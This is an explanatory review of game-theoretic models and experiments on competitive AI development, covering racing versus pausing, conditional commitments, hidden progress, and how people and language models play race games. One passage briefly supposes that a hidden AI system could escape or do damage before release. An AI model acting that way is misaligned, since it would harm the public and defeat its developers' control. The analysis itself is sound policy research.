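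*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can only race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. As in the LessWrong model, a mutual pause can last if both states fear catastrophe enough. But when the gap between them is large, the leader may also pause while the laggard races. The leader is worried about catastrophe and still has a good chance of winning at a slower pace, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake.

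### How much speed a company gains by cutting safety

When cutting corners gains little speed, restraint puts a developer at less of a disadvantage. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a higher μ, which makes cutting corners matter less to who wins, always lowers the risk. They suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

Making the technology safer doesn't always reduce the risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low hostility, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither deploys anything while one is behind, and both deploy a safer version if the laggard catches up. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore make disaster more likely overall,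 because both states would then deploy their most powerful version. When hostility is high, states may already be deploying their most powerful technology, in which case making it safer does reduce the risk.

A promise to spend more on safety has the same weakness if labs can still choose their speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes into capability research. In the baseline, that share is 50%, the race takes 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the last two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario, not an estimate.

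In Gan's model, each lab at first uses 5% of its computing power for safety. If every lab has to use 25%, the labs raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. A common limit on research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would reduce the risk to 6%. Gan probably overstates how far labs would offset extra safety work, because the labs take the computing power from their customers and the model leaves out the lost revenue.

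In Gan's model, the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk in the race compared with the common limit, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. The rest arises because each lab ignores the harm it does to the others. The prize's share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

### Uncertainty about rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their two-state race, a state that is ahead by some amount wins with probability

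1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 98% chance when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then makes a large difference to who wins.

Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In other races, it is safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. A developer that shows rivals its progress may therefore reduce competition if they are well ahead or well behind, but not if they are level and a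 small lead would decide the race.

The race to build the atomic bomb shows how much a mistaken belief about a rival can matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser can cause a disaster too. Each state's precautions then reduce only part of the danger but benefit both states, so both take fewer. This assumption may fit AI better than the original one, that only the winner's system matters, because a company that comes second still runs and sells its own system.

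### When rivals match restraint and when they exploit it

The case for restraint is strongest when a firm faces a single rival that is already likely to win. Adding a third firm can change the result. In the invented example with three equal firms, if A commits to a speed of 0.8, the other two each speed up from 1.11 to 1.17. Neither is more likely than not to win, so each behaves like an underdog. The risk falls from 33.3% to 31.4%, but it would have fallen to 30.2% if the other two had kept their old speeds. A's expected loss grows from 0.11 to 0.14.

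Gan derives a more general condition. Among equal labs, if one slows down slightly, the others slow down too when

prize / value that each surviving lab keeps > *N*(*N* − 2),

where *N* is the number of labs, and they speed up when the prize is smaller than that. Two labs always slow down together. With three, the prize has to be worth more than 3 times what each lab keeps, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times.

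The condition comes from two opposing effects. When one lab slows down, each of the others has a better chance of winning the prize, and so more to lose in a catastrophe. This gives them a reason to slow down too, especially if the prize is large. But when there are more than two labs, one lab slowing down also makes each of the others' chances of winning more sensitive to speed, which gives them a reason to hurry. So a very large prize makes every lab race, but it can also make rivals more likely to slow down when one lab does.

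The timing of product launches depends on how companies learn whether a product is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies with similar technology that can launch now or test first and launch later. The first to launch gets a larger share of the market, but everyone then learns whether its product is safe. If testing is more informative than watching a rival's launch, the rival's launch gives a company more reason to launch at once, so a rival's delay makes waiting easier. If testing is poor, each company may prefer to let the other launch first and learn from its mistakes. A company that waits then deprives its rival of that information, and the rival may launch instead of waiting.

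Even when rivals follow a lab that slows down, they may slow down less. In Gan's baseline, three labs are exactly on the boundary, so the others don't respond if one makes a very small cut. If one lab almost stops, reducing its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three labs accepted the same limit. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did.

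## Models in which AI developers respond to each other over time

In the models discussed so far, developers choose a speed only once. Real developers watch each other, and any of them can speed up again later. A company can therefore slow down on the condition that its rival does too, and the rival knows this when it decides what to do. But the rival may keep working in secret or use the pause to catch up, and the first company may notice too late to respond.

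### Racing and pacing against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research, which neither firm controls, raises a safety threshold at a steady speed *g*, somewhere between zero and one. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, nothing can go wrong. Once it is above, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit is

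*e*^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and both gain if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance with it at speed *g*. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader holds back until then if the wait is worth it. If the firms are slightly past the threshold, they pause until safety research catches up.

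Some invented numbers show how the two compare. Let the discount rate be 0.10 a year, α 0.12, β 0.06 and *g* 0.5. Profits then grow by 6% a year if both firms race and by 3% if both pace. A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate *n* and faces a constant hazard *h* (roughly, the chance of disaster each year) is worth

1 / (0.10 + *h* − *n*).

Mutual pacing carries no hazard, so it is worth 1/0.07, or 14.3 times a year's profit. Mutual racing is worth 1/(0.04 + *h*), where *h* is the hazard. That is 20 at a hazard of 0.01 and 11.1 at 0.05. The table also shows what happens if one firm races forever while the other keeps pacing.

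| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | One races, one paces | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.3 each | 50 and 9.1 | 20 each |
| 0.05 | 14.3 each | 16.7 and 6.7 | 11.1 each |
| 0.08 | 14.3 each | 11.1 and 5.6 | 8.3 each |

If the firms chose only once, the middle row would be a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row a stag hunt. In the top row, both firms simply prefer to race.

The boundaries between these cases are easy to find. Going from half speed to full speed adds 6 percentage points to a firm's profit growth if its rival keeps pacing, but only 3 if its rival speeds up too. In symbols, these are (1 − *g*)α and (1 − *g*)(α − β), and they are the paper's two cutoffs. Below a hazard of 3%, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 3% and 6%, racing and pacing both are. Above 6%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in every situation is not, because a firm that was ahead would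 do better to drop back to the safety threshold for a while. (If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

Firms may be willing to race at a risk the public would not accept. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when racing carries a 1% annual risk of disaster, two firms are better off if both race than if both pace, even though a disaster within 70 years is more likely than not. The model includes only the firms' lost profits from a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they cared about wider losses.

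Faster safety research helps because it reduces what firms gain by racing instead of pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 1.2% and 2.4%, and pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 2%, where it wasn't before. Making the technology less dangerous can backfire by moving the firms from pacing to racing, as it can in Stafford and colleagues' model.

### Why preferring to pace is not enough

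At a hazard of 5%, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but this is the prisoner's dilemma in the middle row of the table. If only one firm promises to pace, its rival can race and get 16.7, while the firm that promised gets 6.7.

A conditional promise does much better. Suppose each firm paces until the other races, and then races forever. This threat lowers the payoff from racing from 16.7 to 11.1, so neither firm wants to start. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when each firm sees the other's progress immediately, the threat can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. The threat is credible in this range of hazards because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Above the upper cutoff, the threat is unnecessary because racing would bring only 11.1 even against a rival that never reacted.

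Still, a firm can't start this cooperation by itself. Racing is also an equilibrium at 5%, because each firm does best by racing if it expects the other to race. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead of its rival considers slowing to the safety threshold until the rival catches up. If the rival then keeps to the threshold too, the result is permanent safety. If the rival always races, slowing is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

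Restraint can also come too late. While firms wait above the threshold, their profits stop growing and the hazard continues. With a 5% hazard and the same invented numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research needs less than about 3.6 years to catch up. If it needs longer, two evenly matched firms both prefer to keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

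### Progress that rivals can't see

All this assumes that a firm notices at once when its rival speeds up. In practice, outsiders see a firm's products but may know little about the stronger models it is developing. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag of length *L*, during which a firm's internal work stays hidden and does not yet affect profits or risk. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts, and the rival never closes that gap.

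With the numbers above and a 5% hazard, secret racing is worth

16.7 − 5.6 × *e*^(−0.06*L*).

With no lag this is 11.1, as before. It overtakes the 14.3 from pacing at a lag of about 14 years, and pacing then collapses. The longest tolerable lag is 5.4 years at a hazard of 4% and 2.5 years at 3.5%. At 3%, no lag is tolerable. These limits are long only because everything in the example happens slowly. If every rate were ten times higher, the limits would be a tenth as long, and 2.5 years would become three months.

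Pacing survives any lag above the upper cutoff but fails even with a very short lag below the lower one. Between the two cutoffs, each firm has a reason to let its rival see what it is building, and Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators as one way to do that. But in their model, a hidden system is harmless until release. If a system can escape or do damage before then, secret racing is more dangerous for everyone and probably a little less tempting for the company that does it.

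Publishing research would reduce the incentive to race much more than showing that the research exists. In the model of three labs described earlier, Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group if each published every capability finding immediately, because no lab could then get ahead of the others. Real labs publish late and keep some findings back, which restores part of the incentive to race. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

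### Stopping for good

A firm that can restart development at any time can credibly threaten to resume if its rival does not hold back, but its promise to stay stopped is less credible. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which a firm that stops can never restart. In this model, the danger comes from building more capable systems, not from having them, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

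If firms can see each other, a rival's reaction to a stop depends on when it happens. While the gain from further development outweighs the hazard, the rival continues, so a firm that stops early gives the rival a lead. Once the hazard outweighs the gain, the rival stops immediately, so the first firm can stop without being exploited. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to more than two firms because the last one still developing would stop, so the one before it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first.

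This chain breaks when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In one of the paper's examples, the discount rate is 0.1 and the extreme hazard is 1, which means about a 63% chance of disaster in each period. Measured in multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.2. If a rival takes one period on average to notice a stop, stopping first is worth 4.7, far more than racing forever. But if the rival has already stopped, racing until news of the stop arrives is worth 6.9, so each firm would prefer to stop second. If the news takes more than 15 periods on average, stopping first is worth less than racing forever, and there is an equilibrium in which neither firm stops and disaster is certain.

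Faster news about a rival's actions doesn't always help when firms doubt each other's rationality. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it to race whatever happens. If news takes three periods on average to arrive, two rational firms may either stop at once or race for ever. If it takes two periods, they always race, because each firm loses little by continuing while it waits for proof that the other has stopped, and so neither stops first. If it takes half a period, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

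A little trust is enough to make a firm stop racing here only because the hazard is so high. If the hazard were lower, racing would be worth more, and a firm would need more confidence in its rival before it stopped.

### Short races, long races and penalties

Firms in these models work out the best reply to everything a rival might do. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assume that developers copy whoever is doing well and occasionally try something else. A race takes many rounds, and a careless developer finishes *s* times as fast as a careful one. A careless developer that wins loses everything with probability *p*, but unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's models, this disaster doesn't hurt the careful developer.

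In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything earned on the way. Suppose carelessness makes a developer *s* = 1.5 times as fast. Two careless developers then share the prize sooner than two careful ones, but they lose it with probability *p*, and careful pairs do better when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, developers end up careless even though they would all earn more if they were all careful. With more than two teams, this range is wider, because one careless team is enough to beat all the others.

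Han and colleagues also include developers that are careful in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. In a short race this makes almost no difference, because by the time such a developer reacts, its opponent is too far ahead to catch. At a 75% risk of disaster, the simulated population is careless 81% of the time. In a very long race, the income from each round counts for more than the distant prize, and losing one round matters little. At the same risk, the population is then careless at most 20% of the time. Copying the opponent works better than unconditional caution when carelessness is hard to detect.

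Conditional restraint is therefore harder to sustain when developers believe the race will end soon. Han and colleagues warn that announcing AGI's imminent arrival could itself speed up the race and weaken safety.

An agreement made before the race starts can avoid the problem of the lost first round. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models two developers that can promise each other to be careful. The promise counts only if both make it, and a penalty slows down a developer that promises and then cheats. At moderate risk, the most successful strategy is to be careful with a partner that has promised, punish it if it cheats, and race against anyone who refuses to promise. A developer that refuses therefore doesn't get a careful opponent to exploit.

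Han and colleagues compare these agreements with penalties for all careless developers, whether or not they promised anything. When a penalty slows its target a lot and the developer imposing it only a little, penalising everyone suppresses carelessness even at risks below 33%, where two careless developers would earn more than two careful ones. The paper calls this over-regulation. When a penalty slows both developers equally, general penalties leave a lot of carelessness at middling levels of risk. Voluntary agreements reduce it, although some developers then promise and cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalty.

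The model measures welfare by the developers' own average payoff, so "over-regulation" has a narrow meaning here. If a careless system also harms people outside the race, a general rule may be justified even where the model's results favour leaving developers alone. The case for agreements at moderate risk still holds, but only if breaking an agreement carries a substantial penalty. Without one, only developers who intended to cheat would join.

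### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026) is much more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan uses real-options theory, which treats an irreversible investment as one a firm can make now or delay. A larger possible loss is normally a reason to wait, but Tan argues that this reason disappears when the loss falls on everyone.

Two players are close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the winner gets a prize *V*. Otherwise both players lose *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

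leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

If π = 0.8, *D* = 200, *I* = 10 and *V* = 40, the leader's expected payoff is 32 − 40 − 10 = −18 and the follower's is −40. Because the leader loses less, each player races to be first despite expecting a loss, like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from *V* = 12.5 to *V* = 62.5, and a worse disaster would raise the upper end.

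A player that thinks its system is safer has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it believes that its chance of success is 80% and its rival's is only 70%, winning the race reduces its expected loss from disaster by a further 20. In this model, concern about safety can make a careful developer race harder.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. But that comparison of payoffs assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys. If both can wait, as in the LessWrong model, each gets zero, which is better than the leader's payoff of −18. Inside the suicide region, this makes the game a stag hunt, in which a credible conditional pause could hold. Tan discusses a similar result from Abraham and colleagues and replies that it applies before a race starts. Once a race is under way, Tan argues, each player has to expect its rival to keep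 going. The disagreement is about whether a race can still be called off after it has begun.

In Tan's comparison, waiting also does not make the rival's system safer, although in the full model the chance of success rises with time spent on safety research. If a visible delay by one player made the other confident enough to spend longer on safety, the disaster term would no longer cancel out.

Tan's own remedies are also commitments, but they concern money instead of speed. A developer could post a large sum that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To bring deployment into line with the players' joint interest, the sum would have to be 2*D*, which Tan admits nobody could pay, though smaller sums would help. Alternatively, the players could agree in advance that the winner will share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser's share would have to be about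 44%, which is a lot to give up, but a developer could promise it without slowing down.

### How far behind a rival is

A pause gives the other side time to catch up, which may matter more than any promises the two have made. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to absorb as the gap closes and must rely more on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months rather than six to catch up.

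That gives the leader some room for unilateral restraint. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research. If both pause for 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27%. But a mutual pause can last longer, and at 24 months the risk falls to 7%. These figures assume that all danger ends as soon as one country completes its programme safely. If the other country's programme instead remains dangerous until it too is complete, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

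Each country still has a reason to cheat. In Gan's example, keeping a mutual pause is worth 2.5, getting away with a secret advance is worth 3.2, and both racing is worth 1. If getting caught leads to a race, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But inspectors have to detect a secret programme before it catches up, and chips keep improving and multiplying during the pause. After two years, a secret programme would need only 5.7 months to catch up, down from 12. Inspectors would need to work faster, at greater cost, and after about 19 months the inspections would cost more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of inspections could extend this to almost 32 months. If inspections cost twice as much, no agreement would be worth making.

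These dates depend heavily on what counts as losing. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the same scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause while its rival cheated would still finish first, because its research is much faster. If only finishing first matters, the leader can be far more patient.

### Why the models disagree

All of these models centre on two parties. They differ in what the winner gets, whether a party that falls behind can catch up, and whether a pause can end.

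| Model | What the winner gets | Can a laggard catch up? | Can a pause end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing at a safety threshold | Higher profits | Yes, if the leader slows | Yes |
| Stopping for good | Higher profits | Yes, if the leader has stopped | No |
| Evolutionary race | The whole prize | Not in a short race | Yes, between rounds |
| Pre-emption | The whole prize | No | Yes, until someone deploys |
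| Pause between two countries | Control over AI | Yes, within a year | Yes |

Optimists and pessimists probably disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the prize. A company can deter a rival from racing by threatening to race in response, but only if there would still be something left to win. If the first to finish takes everything, that threat fails, and conditional restraint has to rest on an agreement made beforehand, with a penalty for breaking it. If companies go on selling competing products for years, a company that cheats has future profits to lose. Today's market for AI models looks more like the second case, but pessimists doubt it would stay that way after one company built a system that could automate its own research.

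A leader that knows its rival can catch up has less reason to risk pausing alone. But in the pacing model, the follower's ability to catch up also makes cooperation possible, because the two firms pace together once they are level. A follower that expected the leader to speed away again would have little reason to slow down.

A reversible pause is easier to start because a company can resume work if it finds its rival cheating, but the rival learns less from it for the same reason. A permanent stop is a commitment in Schelling's full sense, but it leaves the company no way to punish a rival that continues development. Gan's agreement is a compromise between the two, in which each side may restart only if there is a truthful public finding that the other has advanced.

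## Experiments with people, language models and simulation games

In the models so far, developers choose the most profitable response to a rival or gradually copy whoever is doing best. Real people may be more trusting or more spiteful. Experiments can show how they behave when the experimenter controls the payoffs and what each participant sees.

### People in an AI race

The most direct evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Their average age was under 30, and 44% were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

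Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, both chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time. A safe move took a company forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more in that round: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

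The risk applied only at the end of the game, and only to the winner. A winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser kept the small earnings from the rounds.

| Maximum risk for the winner | Share of unsafe moves, from round 2 |
|---|---|
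| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% versions, and they found no difference. They added the 10% version later, and people played somewhat less safely in it. The researchers had also expected people who took bigger gambles in a separate task to play unsafe more often, but found no such link.

They then looked for other patterns, so the remaining results are exploratory. In the clearest one, the odds that a player chose the unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played unsafe as after the rival played safe. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a safe move would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. But the effect is much smaller and just misses statistical significance in the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others.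 Some of what looks like a reaction to the rival's last move may therefore be a difference between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe. This effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also disappears among players who had just played unsafe. In a simpler regression, players in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

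### What a player who promised safety could expect

Players in this experiment could not make binding promises, and the researchers list commitment as a subject for later work, so any lesson about commitment is an inference. If people tend to reciprocate safe moves, a player who always plays safe should face a more careful rival than a reckless player would.

However, participants who saw a safe move couldn't be sure that another would follow. A rival who knows that every later move will be safe needs only one unsafe move to win. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that move wins by half a step and carries a 10% risk of losing everything. The rival can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both always play safe, while the player who promised safety gets less than 9.

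A promise to start safe and then copy the rival's last move works better. Of four simple strategies the researchers compared, it is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is 90%, though it isn't one at 10% or 60%. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays unsafe, the copier finishes half a step behind and earns about 17 units. The winner can expect only about 12, because it will probably lose everything. The copier does better because the setback in this game hits only the winner, whereas an AI disaster might also hurt the company in second place.

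### Leading by example

Public-goods experiments come closer to testing a unilateral commitment. In a typical version, four people each receive 20 tokens, and every token put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributed token therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so each person earns most by contributing nothing, as in a prisoner's dilemma with four players. To study leadership, experimenters let one person contribute first, in view of the others. The leader can't take the contribution back, which makes it a real commitment, although it lasts only one round.

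*Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006) found that groups contributed more when a leader chose first than when everyone chose at once. If everyone cared only about money, the leader's example would change nothing, because the followers would still earn most by keeping their tokens. The increase was especially large when the leader could exclude other members. It made no significant difference whether one person always led or the members took turns. But when groups had to install a leader themselves, only a minority succeeded, even though groups with leaders did much better.

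The power to exclude seems more like something a regulator or industry body might have than something a single AI developer has. Without it, leading can leave the leader worse off. In many of these experiments, followers give more when the leader gives more, but still less than the leader does. In several experiments, total contributions rose little or not at all.

Simon Gächter and Elke Renner found that leaders strongly influenced what followers expected and contributed at the start. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to what other followers had done, and the leader could do little to repair a bad start. If AI companies behave the same way, a careful company's example will influence its rivals most at the beginning, before they have seen each other ignore it.

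Public-goods games also leave out the prize for finishing first. A follower who contributes nothing ends the round with more money than the leader, but doesn't drive the leader out of business.

### Commitments to be tough or soft

Experiments on strategic delegation study commitment in markets where rivals can take each other's sales. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had 72 students in Berlin play the owners and managers of competing companies. Each market had two companies, and each owner publicly chose either a contract that rewarded the manager for profit alone or one that added a bonus for sales. The managers then decided how much to produce.

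In theory, if only one manager has the bonus, that manager sells 28 units and the other cuts back from 20 to 16. The owner who offered the bonus would then earn about 450 instead of 400.

Owners chose the bonus in only 16% to 27% of cases, depending on the version of the experiment. In one version, nobody chose it in the last five of the 15 rounds. Owners avoided it because rivals did not back down. Managers without a bonus produced about 21 to 23 units instead of 16, which punished the aggressive company at some cost to themselves. When the same two companies faced each other throughout, an owner who alone offered the bonus earned only 293 on average.

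But people do sometimes commit to being aggressive. In a similar market, Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues let owners base a manager's pay either on profit and revenue or on performance relative to the rival. Owners chose relative performance more often, although they gave it less extreme weights than theory predicts.

*Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) tested commitments to both restraint and toughness with 180 participants at Tilburg University. Each owner chose how much weight an agent gave to the other owner's earnings. A positive weight made the agent soft on the rival, and a negative weight made it tough. Half of the sessions used a game with strategic complements, in which theory predicts that softness is profitable, and the other half used one with strategic substitutes, in which theory predicts that toughness is profitable.

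| Type of game | Predicted weight on the rival's earnings | Average weight chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic complements | +0.40 | −0.19 |
| Strategic substitutes | −0.40 | −0.38 |

Owners behaved as predicted when toughness was more profitable. When softness (the "fat cat" strategy) was more profitable, they still chose to be tough about 60% of the time. They earned 44.6 on average, almost exactly the 44.4 that theory predicts without delegation. They could have earned 67.2 if both sides had been as soft as theory predicts.

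One explanation is that the agents were already softer than their instructions called for, so an owner had less to gain by making an agent softer still. Potters and Yang calculate that, given how the agents behaved, the best weight was slightly negative. So people may show some restraint towards each other without any promise, and a promise may then add little. The experiment gives much less reason to expect companies to discover the benefits of soft commitments by themselves.

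All these owners could see each other's contracts. In theory, a contract changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival can see it. Potters and Yang also cite research on real executive pay that fits this theory. Bloomfield found that companies in concentrated industries that compete on quantity relied more on revenue-based pay, but only after a rule forced them to disclose what they paid.

### Language models in similar dilemmas

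AI agents may one day make some of these decisions for companies, and researchers already use them as stand-ins for people. In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how seven language models played the race game. Each model played both sides of 30 races.

| Player | Share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
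| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Players with similar averages can behave differently. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into only three. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next move for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, with about half of the predictive weight in each case. For GPT-5-nano, it had only 4% of the weight, so a rival's restraint would probably have little effect on a model like that.

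Instructions affected the models' choices far more than temperament affected people's. For the models tested with a full range of personas, changing the persona from a very cautious executive to a very daring one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. It would therefore be hard to tell whether a model's choice reflected the race or the wording of its prompt.

The study also included races between three, four and five players, but only with two OpenAI models. In groups of three, four and five, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither shows the steady rise in danger that some theoretical models of races predict when more competitors join. However, the payoffs changed with group size, and the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of language model, group size and risk.

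It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail for a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race.

Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on single decisions set in realistic stories. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated in 47% of cases on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In the stag hunts, where trust should be enough for cooperation, the average was only 57%. GPT-5-nano was the most careful model in the race game but reached mutual cooperation in 49% of the prisoner's dilemmas, so caution in one game seems to be a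 poor guide to caution in another.

The stories affected the results. When the researchers gave the models only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time.

Cobben and colleagues also tested promises by adding text about a binding agreement to the prompts of six models. Across all the games, this raised the share of choices that were best for both sides together by only 3 percentage points, from 62%. A trusted mediator who privately advised each side raised it by 31 points.

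The agreements did harm in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When one model promised restraint by agreeing to swerve, the other often took advantage and drove straight on. Because both sides did this, crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

### Acting out an AI race

Simulation games give players far more freedom than experiments do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then decides what happens.

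Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and training courses. Five larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance.

Company teams tended to stress safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Agreements to slow down usually needed a government to step in, for example by nationalising a company or partnering with it, and even then deception was common. Teams regularly stole each other's models or research secrets. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. When a game ended well, the players had almost always found a way to coordinate.

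These stories suggest ways restraint could fail that the simpler experiments leave out. A company's promise to a government may not reach the people who set its research budget. Theft may also wipe out the lead that a leader was counting on when it paused.

But the games can't show how likely any of this is. The facilitators never compared games in which a team could make a binding promise with games in which it couldn't. They also decided the results of players' actions, including how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. The list of recurring patterns comes from the memories of three facilitators who had helped design the game, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Even players who worried about AI risk often ended up racing. That could be a warning about real races, or players may have raced because the game was about racing.

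### Stakes, samples and missing rules

A person who risks a £2 prize may behave differently when a company's survival is at stake. Larger payments would help a little, but no experiment can make participants fear for their lives. The race game also lacked the shared danger that gives rivals a reason to slow down in many of the race models, because only a player who had taken risks could suffer the final setback.

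The participants were also individuals who made quick, anonymous decisions. An AI company's decisions involve its board, investors and engineers, who may disagree, and its staff can resign if it breaks a promise. These pressures might make restraint easier to maintain, or they might push a company to race when its chief executive would prefer to wait.

The race experiment also left out secret progress, because players saw every move as soon as a round ended. Players had no way to inspect a rival's work or pay to back up a promise.

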